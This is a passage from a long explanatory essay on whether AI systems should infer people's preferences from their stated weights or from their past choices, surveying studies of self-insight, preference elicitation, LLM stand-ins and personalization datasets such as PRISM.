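The user's choices are the same as before, but the recommendation is different. The stated weights now have a 0.66 probability of describing what the user wants, and flat A stays ahead. After ten picks of B, the first explanation has a probability near zero, while real love of light and dazzlement have about 0.5 each and will stay equal however many more flats the user books. If the assistant had started out thinking real love of light was twice as likely as dazzlement, it would continue to think so after any number of bookings.

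The assistant needs another kind of evidence, such as the user's note about bright rooms, an answer given a week after the viewing, or a complaint about the journey three months after moving in. Even then, it has to assume that answers given calmly or from experience deserve more trust than those given in excitement.

Stated weights raise a similar problem, because people also misstate what they want in systematic ways. A careful model would account for how people state weights as well as how they choose. In 2002 Anderson and Benjamin Hobbs published a Bayesian method for measuring one such distortion, *scale compatibility*, which leads people to give extra weight to an attribute that uses the same units as their answer. Before correcting for a pattern like this, an analyst has to decide that it is an error.

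Pooling works best when the errors are random, because the noise in a person's inconsistent choices averages out as they make more of them, and the prior matters less and less. If the errors lean in one direction, the model needs help from the person, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Inferring weights for heart transplants

Current AI research includes parts of both versions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), a study of American heart transplants, infers weights from holistic choices and then has an AI system optimize them.

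Studies of organ allocation usually ask which of two patients should come first, as the kidney experiment did. Zilberstein and colleagues think such questions mix up means and ends. Instead, they asked people to compare whole outcomes for the transplant system, each described in terms of six goals. In one comparison, option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A and 0.7 more years of life per donor heart, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could pick A, pick B or say it was too close to call.

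Each answer rules out some sets of weights. The program uses up to 30 questions to narrow the possibilities quickly, then switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to reach a given precision if the answers are consistent. The 26 people who finished, recruited through academic communities, needed about 40 questions on average and 74 at most. Those who gave up stopped after about eight questions, and the researchers left them out, so the results describe fairly patient people.

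The average weights were:

| Goal | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Shorter distances for donor hearts | 0.04 |

Participants then answered ten more questions as a test. Their own inferred weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding questions they called too close to decide. Most of the misses were narrow, and the 80 per cent rose to 94 per cent when the researchers accepted any answer within 0.1 of agreeing with the weights.

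Thirteen participants explained some of their choices in writing, which let the researchers test whether stated reasons add anything to inferred weights. They gave language models each person's answers and explanations, in some versions with the inferred weights as well. The best of these predicted 79 per cent of the test answers, against 82 per cent for the weights alone. The difference is only four answers out of 130, too few to show that the explanations made predictions worse. But the result suggests that language models can't yet reliably improve on a simple weighted sum by reading people's explanations.

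Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to score well under the average weights, and tested it in a simulation with real patient records from 2019. The current American policy reached 66 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, and the new one reached 95 per cent. The new policy also raised the years of life gained per donor heart from 4.5 to 10.1, and did at least slightly better on everything except distance.

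Those scores are only as good as the inferred weights they use. Phillips would want the participants to see the numbers and the policy, and to say whether anything made them uneasy. Someone who answered 40 questions honestly might still be surprised that they had given transplants for disadvantaged patients a weight of 0.09.

### Tools that let people correct the weights

Some software lets people see and change weights that a machine has worked out. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses online reviews to help people choose things like office printers or hotels. A language model drafts a list of criteria and compares them in pairs to produce weights. The user can then change the weights, and the system adjusts the comparisons to keep them consistent.

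CritLens also shows the reviews that no criterion covers. A buyer who reads that a printer's driver failed after a macOS update may realize that compatibility matters and add it to the list, as the flat-hunter added quiet. In the case studies, the first draft of the criteria covered less than 60 per cent of the reviews. Only 57 per cent of the comparison tables that language models generated were consistent enough to use, so users have good reason to check them.

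The weights in CritLens start as the language model's guess about what buyers in general care about. The system doesn't infer them from the user's own choices. Podium, an older tool that Wu and colleagues describe, comes closer to doing so. Its users drag items into the order they prefer, and it infers weights from that order. An assistant for the flat-hunter could combine the two approaches by inferring weights from a ranking and then letting the user correct them. It would have to watch for the user anchoring on the suggested weights.

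### Language models as stand-ins

Instead of bothering the user, developers could ask a language model to answer on the user's behalf. Ford and colleagues tested whether such answers are consistent enough to use. They gave short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked the models about prices in two ways.

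To apply the test to the flats, suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most €1,700 a month for flat A and €1,500 for flat B. The rents are €1,200 and €900, so A is worth €500 more than it costs and B €600 more, which makes B better by €100. The researchers would then ask the model directly how much B's rent would have to change to make the two flats equally attractive. A consistent answer would be that B's rent would have to rise by €100. An answer that it would have to fall by €50 would reverse the ranking and put A ahead.

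The researchers asked each model each question 15 times to separate real contradictions from random variation. All six models failed the overall consistency test. The two kinds of question gave reliably different answers in 42 to 88 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these differences didn't change which offer came out ahead, but they did in one to six of the 48 comparisons per model.

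So a language model that fills in for the user can reproduce the conflict it was meant to settle. Ford and colleagues point out that people are inconsistent too, but they didn't ask people the same questions, so they can't say whether the models are worse. Still, the flat-hunter can decide which of two contradictory answers they meant, while a model answering for them has no preference of its own to consult. Ford and colleagues advise developers to check a model's answers against real human judgments where possible.

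### What OpenAI tells its models to do

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for other evidence. A new passage covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

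In effect, this is a strong prior on the stated weights. But the Spec doesn't let the model silently update to a different decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision.

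An assistant that followed this policy would tell the flat-hunter that they had picked the brighter flat twice and ask whether they wanted to change their weights. It would keep using the original weights until they answered. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

The policy is harder to apply when the system can't ask the user, such as when the landlord wants an answer by noon and the user is on a plane. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases like this one.

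## Whether people know what drives their choices

An assistant can show the flat-hunter the conflict between their weights and their choices and ask how to resolve it, but this helps only if they can give a useful answer. If they can't, the case for following their choices is stronger. A weight of 0.6 on commute is only the user's theory about themselves if people don't know what drives their choices, and a friend's guess might be just as accurate. If people do know, a gap between weights and choices needs another explanation, such as a missing criterion, a misunderstood range or a habit the user would like to break. Psychologists call the agreement between a person's stated and captured weights *self-insight*, and they have disagreed for decades about how much of it people have.

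### The older evidence

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made famous the view that people have little insight into what drives their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using general theories about what would plausibly cause such choices. Harries (1995) summarizes the pattern in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*: people miss things that influenced them and report things that didn't.

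The stocking experiment is weak evidence about whether people know how they weigh criteria, however. The stockings were identical, so participants had no differences to weigh, and the experiment shows that people can overlook an influence they had never thought of. Someone could make that mistake and still know how much rent matters to them compared with light.

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed more direct tests in 1971. In a typical study, people judge a long series of cases and then divide 100 points among the attributes to show how much each one counted. The researcher compares those points with weights from a regression on the judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people tend to overstate how much minor attributes matter and understate how much the few most important ones do. In a 1970 experiment that Harries describes, students judged countries by four attributes, and 98 per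 cent said they had used all four. The regressions indicated that only 26 per cent had.

Harries found a similar pattern among British family doctors, who judged hypothetical patients described by 12 or 13 pieces of information. On average, only four of these affected a doctor's judgments. The doctors' stated policies also resembled each other more than the policies inferred from their judgments did, perhaps because the doctors were partly repeating what they had learned about good practice.

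In another experiment, 30 of the doctors had to choose which information about each patient to look at. Their earlier ratings of importance matched what they looked at better than what changed their judgments. According to *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), which appears to report the same research, doctors may know how much attention they pay to information but not how much it affects their judgments. Similarly, the flat-hunter could call the commute the most important criterion because they check it on every listing, even if nearly every flat they consider is close enough to work and they choose between them based on light.

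### Recognizing a policy

People might know more about how they make judgments than they can put into numbers. In 1989 Reilly and Doherty had 40 students judge job offers described by 19 attributes. The students' ratings of each attribute's importance had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the weights inferred from their judgments when they gave the ratings before the task, and 0.44 when they gave them afterwards. Yet when the students saw everyone's inferred weights, they picked out their own far more often than they would have by guessing. Students who judged possible roommates in a 1992 study could also recognize their own weights.

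Harries repeated the test with doctors about ten months after they had made their judgments. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of captured weights, one of them their own, and had three guesses, so guessing at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time. For decisions about cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors found their own chart, and for decisions about preventing migraines, 12 of 30 did.

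Harries doubts that recognition reveals hidden knowledge. A flat-hunter who knows only that they care unusually strongly about light could pick the chart with the tallest bar for light. The doctors who recognized their own charts hadn't stated their weights significantly more accurately than the doctors who didn't. They were also no better at recognizing their captured weights than their stated ones. In most of the conditions in Reilly and Doherty's 1992 study, students recognized their stated weights more often than their captured ones.

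### A more optimistic result

Morris and colleagues tested self-insight on a larger scale, with 1,144 people in five studies. Three of the studies used the task from the first section, in which participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it.

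Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to completely. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute
- counting every attribute they considered equally
- noting which option was better on an attribute, but not by how much

The researchers fitted six decision models to each person's choices, covering the full weighted sum and the possible combinations of shortcuts. They then compared the fitted weights with the weights each person reported.

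| | Homes (same pairs for everyone) | Homes (different pairs for each person) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported all their shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

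About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films. These people could get a correlation of 1 just by naming that attribute, and most were able to. But the table shows that the correlations stayed fairly high when these people were excluded. People were worse at describing their shortcuts, although they did two to three times as well as chance.

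People's accuracy about what drove their choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The flat-hunter would be near the bottom, because their three stated weights correlate at −0.56 with their captured ones. How people chose, how well the models fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy. These included people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves, so an assistant can't identify users with good self-insight by asking them whether they have it.

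Morris and colleagues recruited observers for the other two studies to find out whether participants knew anything an outsider couldn't work out. Each observer watched all 100 of one participant's choices and then tried to report that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below what the participants achieved without a bonus.

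The participants may have had introspective access to their choices, or they may have drawn on memories and beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked. Morris and colleagues think introspection is more likely, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. For an assistant, the accuracy of the user's report matters more than how the user arrived at it.

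The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average. The experts' average prediction for the shortcuts, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

### What a high correlation leaves open

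A correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that an assistant would recommend the same flat with either set of weights. Two sets can correlate highly even if one is much more even than the other. Suppose someone's captured weights are 0.8 for commute, 0.15 for rent and 0.05 for light, but they report 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.83. Flat A beats flat B by 0.79 to 0.46 with the captured weights, but flat B wins by 0.60 to 0.57 with the reported ones. The reported weights in this example are too even, which is the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein found.

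Morris and colleagues also measured the average difference between each reported weight and the fitted one. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. Errors of that size could easily change a close decision.

The study shows that people can often report the weights an analyst would infer from their choices. It can't show that stated weights are better than these captured weights, because it used the captured weights as the standard for judging the stated ones. The finding undermines the argument that stated weights are guesswork, but it also gives an assistant with a long record of someone's choices less reason to ask for their weights.

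When people are asked for their weights also affects how accurate they are. Participants reported theirs immediately after making 100 choices, but an assistant usually asks before the search begins. Reilly and Doherty's students were much less accurate when they gave ratings beforehand. The flat-hunter might give better answers after comparing 20 listings than when they first open the app.

Real choices are also messier than the ones in this experiment, which presented every attribute in a table. People may find it harder to notice the influence of an attribute they have to pick out themselves, such as the light in a photograph or the tone of a chatbot's answer. A later section discusses PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, which bears on this problem.

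### Why older studies may have understated self-insight

Part of the difference between Morris and colleagues' results and the older ones may come from the methods. Earlier researchers generally assumed that everyone used a full weighted sum, which best described only 40 per cent of Morris and colleagues' participants. If a flat-hunter instead chooses whichever flat is better on more criteria, weights fitted to a limited number of their choices will probably come out uneven by chance. A truthful report that every criterion counted equally will then look wrong. The researcher also can't calculate a correlation between the reported and fitted weights, because the reported weights are all the same.

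Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, makes a more general point. A self-insight study has to recover a person's policy twice, from their judgments and from their description, and a mismatch may mean that either attempt went wrong. Random error in both measurements lowers the correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of captured weights)

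Reliability is the correlation a researcher would get by taking the same measurement twice. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.58. A reader could mistake that for mediocre self-insight, even though a true correlation of 0.9 means people know their weights very well. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 choices because their simulations showed they needed that many to measure each person's weights accurately.

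Measurement error doesn't explain why people consistently overrate minor attributes, unless the method of asking encourages it. Not all the older results were poor, either. In a 1989 study by Luckett and Hirst, the average correlations in four groups ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, about as high as those for homes. Harries describes self-insight across the older studies as moderate, a less bleak view than the experts seem to have taken from them.

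### A near-chance result for food

Farber's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, suggests instead that people often don't know what drives their choices. Farber had 471 people make 27 choices between pairs of foods that varied on nine attributes, and rank the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing.

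Farber's test was harsher than Morris and colleagues' in one respect. Someone who ranks the top two attributes in the wrong order fails it completely, but could still have a high correlation across all nine. Farber also used about a quarter as many choices to measure the same number of attributes, so the top attribute inferred from those choices may often have been wrong. Farber couldn't identify a systematic strategy for 53.8 per cent of participants, which may mean that they chose erratically or that 27 choices were too few to tell.

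But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The other 46 per cent had an identifiable strategy, and if each of them had relied most on one attribute and ranked it first, the match rate would have been at least 46 per cent. Some may have ranked the attributes by what they thought ought to matter in food, such as nutrition, and then chosen what looked tasty. Self-insight may also be worse for food than for homes, as it was for films. Morris and colleagues measured individual weights more carefully, so their results are better evidence about those weights, but Farber's results are a reason not to assume that people know themselves equally well in every kind of decision.

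### What people leave out

Both studies gave people a list of attributes, but people leave out a lot when they have to write the list themselves. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then saw a longer list, ticked everything relevant to them and marked which of the ticked items they had already thought of. In the paper's first study, they ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had come up with only 6.0 of them on their own.

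The missing objectives were often important. In a second study, participants ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. About 35 per cent had failed to list the objective they now ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

More time didn't solve the problem. In the third study, 28 students choosing summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of those they later ticked. On a nine-point scale, they rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

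A long list may also lead people to tick things that merely sound sensible. Bond and colleagues didn't test this directly. But to check that students were paying attention to the ratings, they included an objective no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. The students rated it only 2.9, so at that stage they weren't calling everything important.

An assistant could therefore help by suggesting criteria, such as noise or heating, before it asks for weights. If it relies on the user's own list, the weights may be accurate for the three criteria listed but omit the one that determines whether the user will like the flat.

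People can also know what matters to them without following a policy that a set of weights can capture. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which patients should receive a kidney. Many participants discussed the relative importance of patients' features or gave patients points for favourable ones. But half used thresholds or other rules under which equal differences in a feature didn't always count equally. For example, someone might care a lot about whether a patient has any dependents but very little about whether they have two or three.

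A single weight on dependents can't express that rule. An additive model can, if the analyst also asks how much each level is worth. But Keswani and colleagues found other difficulties that more questions may not resolve. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. If their preferences were still forming, as described in the earlier discussion of constructed preferences, an imprecise answer may have been accurate.

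### Whether introspection changes the preference

Asking people to examine a preference may change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about an unrelated decision. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between students' ratings and those of trained experts was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

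In another experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some first analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler concluded that analysing reasons can make people focus on the wrong criteria, and that rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. An assistant that asks for weights on a dozen criteria might have either effect.

Students who disagree with experts about jam may simply have different tastes, so agreement with experts is an odd standard for judging their choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better one, people's own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, some after thinking about their reasons. Those students tended to choose a different type of poster, and three weeks later they were less happy with their choice than the others were with theirs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that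 people who think about their reasons focus on those that are easy to put into words, and that their original feelings later return.

The MIT Press Reader raises other doubts about the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, although five people are too few to show much. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had just written.

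Later researchers tested a stronger claim, that people decide better if they are distracted and leave the choice to unconscious thought. This claim has not held up well. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not. That doesn't directly test Wilson and Schooler's result, because thinking about a choice is different from writing down reasons for it. Other experiments in this line of research give more support to stated weights. Most people chose the option with the highest total according to their own importance ratings, whether they had thought carefully, decided immediately or been distracted first.

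An assistant can guard against the effect by asking for the user's overall reaction to a few flats before asking for reasons or weights. If the user's ranking changes after they fill in the form, the assistant can ask, preferably a few days later, which ranking they stand by. The poster experiment is some reason not to assume that the more reasoned answer is better.

### Accurate weights and endorsed weights

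Even if people knew exactly how they choose, that wouldn't show that they want an assistant to act on the weights they report. Someone can know that they decide by price alone and still think that's a bad habit. Morris and colleagues asked participants how they had chosen. They also asked how people should choose in the task, but didn't analyse those answers in their paper.

The flat-hunter who wrote "I always fall for bright rooms" has good self-insight in this sense. If a form asks what has driven their choices, they should give light the highest weight, perhaps the 0.5 an analyst would infer. They may still give light 0.1 when asked what the assistant should look for, and both answers can be accurate.

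## Which of the two predicts what people want from an AI system

Morris and colleagues found that people could often describe how they had just chosen between homes. An AI system has to use such a description to predict choices the person hasn't made yet, and the description may be only a few sentences on a settings page. Recent experiments have compared how well AI systems predict people's choices from their descriptions and from their past choices.

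### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller didn't want but hadn't thought to rule out. The agent might have been able to predict this from the traveller's earlier bookings.

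To test this idea, Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between similar lotteries for them. They could see their 13 choices while they wrote, had to spend at least a minute on the prompt, and knew that the agent's decisions might determine their bonus.

The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's choices and another copy that participant's prompt. Participants also made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the copies.

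| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices predicted better than prompts by a statistically clear but small margin, less than half a question out of 13. Compared with knowing nothing, prompts improved prediction about two-thirds as much as choices did.

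Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions. Easy questions reveal little because one lottery is plainly better and nearly everyone picks it. Claude also seems to have used the choices well, given that a standard economic model of risk aversion fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75 per cent of the new ones.

The design helped both agents. People wrote their prompts while looking at a record of their own behaviour, which a user filling in a settings page doesn't have. The agent given the choices had to predict more choices of the same kind, some of which were only slightly altered from the first set.

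### What the prompts left out

Claude's prompts did better than people's, so words can convey most of the information in the choices. People's prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in people's prompts, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's. An instruction to take the highest chance of winning doesn't specify how much larger a prize must be to justify a smaller chance.

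Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Some may also have stopped writing early, since the gap between the two agents was smaller for more patient people and for those more comfortable with AI. Having an AI system write the prompt doesn't always help. When GPT-5.4 wrote prompts from the choices and acted on them, it predicted 71 per cent, no better than with people's own prompts. It predicted 74 per cent with prompts Claude wrote.

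The choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of participants and the prompt for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation must be luck, because with only 13 questions, each one counts for almost eight percentage points.

But both agents were systematically less accurate for people whose preferences reversed in a way that violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Many people prefer a guaranteed €30 to an 80 per cent chance of €40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of €40 to a 25 per cent chance of €30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory their preference shouldn't change. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. The two agents did about equally well among people with none, but each reversal went with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the prompt agent's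 accuracy and 2.6 points in the other agent's.

A person who reverses may have a more complicated preference that includes valuing certainty for its own sake. That preference would be harder to write down than a simple rule, but the person's choices would reflect it without their having to state it.

### Which agent people trust, and which evidence the agent trusts

Participants also had to decide which agent would act for them, the one given their choices or the one given their prompt. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent, which isn't significantly better than chance. 82 per cent picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant therefore can't find the more accurate source just by asking users which one to follow.

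An agent that receives both needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Claude's predictions from the prompt and from the choices differed on 25 per cent of questions. Given both kinds of information, it followed the prompt in 67 per cent of those conflicts. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt in 49 per cent of its conflicts. Ellis and Huang connect this difference to training, because Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and OpenAI relies on human feedback. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

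Their figures also show how often each source was right when the two disagreed. When two agents predict different answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. If the choices are 3 percentage points more accurate overall and conflicts make up 25 per cent of questions, the choices must be right in about 56 per cent of conflicts and the prompt in about 44 per cent. Claude usually sided with the prompt, which was only slightly less accurate and which the person had written as an instruction.

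Two assistants could therefore make different decisions for the same user, given the same instructions and history. One might recommend flat A to the flat-hunter, while the other recommends flat B.

### What people say they value in an answer

The qualities of a chatbot's answer are harder to measure than the prizes and probabilities of a lottery, which everyone can see. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains people's stated priorities for AI systems and their ratings of real answers. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was for a language model to be factual, helpful, safe and creative, to write well, to reflect their values and to summarize several viewpoints. Each participant then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

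Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 rated answers from 1,396 participants. They wanted to know whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more. To find out, they let the reward for attribute k vary with the person:

reward for attribute k from person i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here βₖ is the average reward and Sᵢₖ is how important person i says the attribute is, relative to the other six. If people reward what they say they value, γₖ should be positive.

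For the test, Chen and colleagues began with measures of each attribute that a computer can calculate from the text. They measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalized words, safety by counting phrases that express caution, and helpfulness by calculating how close the answer was in meaning to the question. With these measures, the average γ was close to zero, so stated priorities predicted almost nothing about what people rewarded.

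They then tried two other measures. The first was a weighted mixture of 12 text features, with each feature weighted by how well it predicted what participants perceived in an answer. The second ignored the answer's text and used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote it. A model scored high on factuality if those participants had found its answers especially factual.

| Measure of the attributes | Average γ, in rating points |
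|---|---|
| Text measure designed for each attribute | 0.08 |
| Mixture of text features | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 |

People who prioritised factuality favoured models that others found factual. The effect is modest, about one point on a 100-point scale for a typical difference in priority, but clearly above zero.

### Ignorance or a bad measure?

Changing the measure revealed a connection, which suggests that people have at least some idea of what they reward. An analyst who saw only the first row of that table might miss this and conclude that people don't know what they want from AI.

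The text measures also had little relation to participants' own judgments of the answers. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer, and cautious phrases were unrelated to how safe they found it. Suppose an analyst measured light in the flat-hunter's past choices by counting windows. If the flat-hunter loves light and turned down a flat with six windows facing a wall, the analyst might wrongly conclude that they don't care about light.

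Chen and colleagues considered other explanations. Opinions averaged over many people contain less random error than a word count, which would strengthen the connection, but that is still a fault in the text measures and not in the participants' self-knowledge. Some models may also have been better at everything, since the seven scores rose and fell together across the 21 models, with an average correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers removed this general quality, the average γ was still 0.29. It fell to about zero when they matched each stated priority with the score for a different attribute.

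The scores also come only from answers that participants had chosen, and they describe models rather than individual answers, so the exact size of the connection is uncertain. Even so, the results are more consistent with mismatched measurement than with a general lack of self-insight.

Length, which the survey did not cover, had the largest association with ratings of any feature measured. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, with the model and the other measured features held constant. Closeness to the question was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Participants also found longer answers more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints. People who say they value factual answers but rate longer ones higher may be using length as a sign of information,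 a habit that reward models can exploit.

People could report their preferences about length when the subject came up. In comments after their conversations, some asked for shorter answers and more asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. People's relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes didn't predict how much they rewarded length, so a direct question about length on a settings page might be more informative than one about how much the user values helpfulness.

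### How much personal data helps

A connection between stated priorities and ratings doesn't guarantee useful predictions for one person. Chen and colleagues built a model from everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, and it put 65.8 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order. They then added personal information:

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
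|---|---|
| Stated priorities, in the best of four versions | 0.02 |
| Feature weights from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's past preferences among models | 0.13 |
| The person's comments on other conversations | 0.13 |
| A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information | 1.11 |

Only the last two gains were distinguishable from zero, and the gain from comments was 13 more correct predictions in 10,000. Neither stated priorities nor choices helped much, so these results don't favour choices.

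Yet people differed in how much they rewarded length. On a common scale, the average reward was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If those rewards follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers, but six conversations per person are too few to identify which ones. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. Simulations showed that real differences of that size would produce the same result with so little data.

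In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, two years later to test personalization. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which, and picked their favourite after seeing one answer from each.

| Model | Share of first picks |
|---|---|
| Llama, without extra training | 22.0% |
| Llama, trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
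| Llama, trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to each person's | 31.8% |
| Llama, with a written profile of the person in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's pooled ratings. After full conversations, people rated the individually adapted model only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the model trained on pooled ratings.

The profiles that did poorly weren't purely stated preferences. Some contained only demographic details, and others were summaries that GPT-4o had written from the person's demographics, stated wishes, conversations and past ratings. The models with profiles also wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters against 306 for plain Llama and 355 for the trained models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the profiles no longer had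 a significant disadvantage in people's picks and rankings, while the individually adapted model kept an advantage over plain Llama. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ways of personalizing a model than about whether stated preferences or choices better predict what people want.

### When the choices come from one reader

Personal data may be more useful when each person makes more choices. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people to read 100 pairs of short literary passages and pick the one they preferred in each pair. Beforehand, each reader answered questions about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they looked for in a text, such as rich characters or an original style.

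The best model trained on a single reader's choices predicted 75.8 per cent of that reader's other choices. Models that relied on stated tastes and demographics predicted about 61 to 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of choices. Chung and colleagues tested the best model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the round with the highest test score. Each test had at most ten pairs, so the best of ten rounds could score well partly by luck. A simpler statistical model, trained on the same choices without this selection, scored about 62 per cent, roughly the same as predictions from stated tastes.

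How a system uses the choices also matters. Language models given five of a reader's choices as examples predicted only 55 or 56 per cent correctly, while one given the survey answers and no choices scored 61 per cent. A developer who can only put information into a prompt might do better with stated tastes than with a handful of examples, at least for literature. In the lottery experiment, two choices were enough to match a prompt, but two lotteries differ in only a few numbers, far fewer ways than two passages of fiction do.

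### What market researchers found

Market researchers have compared stated importance with choices for much longer. Their main method for inferring importance, *conjoint analysis*, dates from the 1970s. *ConjointNet* (2025) describes a version in which the analyst infers each attribute's importance from people's choices among products, much as Cash and Oppenheimer did with schools.

A simpler alternative to conjoint analysis is *self-explication*. People rate how desirable each level of an attribute is and how important the attribute is, and the analyst multiplies the two ratings and adds the results across attributes. Comparisons often failed to find that conjoint analysis predicts better, which many marketers had expected because its questions resemble real purchases. In one comparison, combining the two methods predicted slightly worse than self-explication alone, but the difference could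 have been due to chance.

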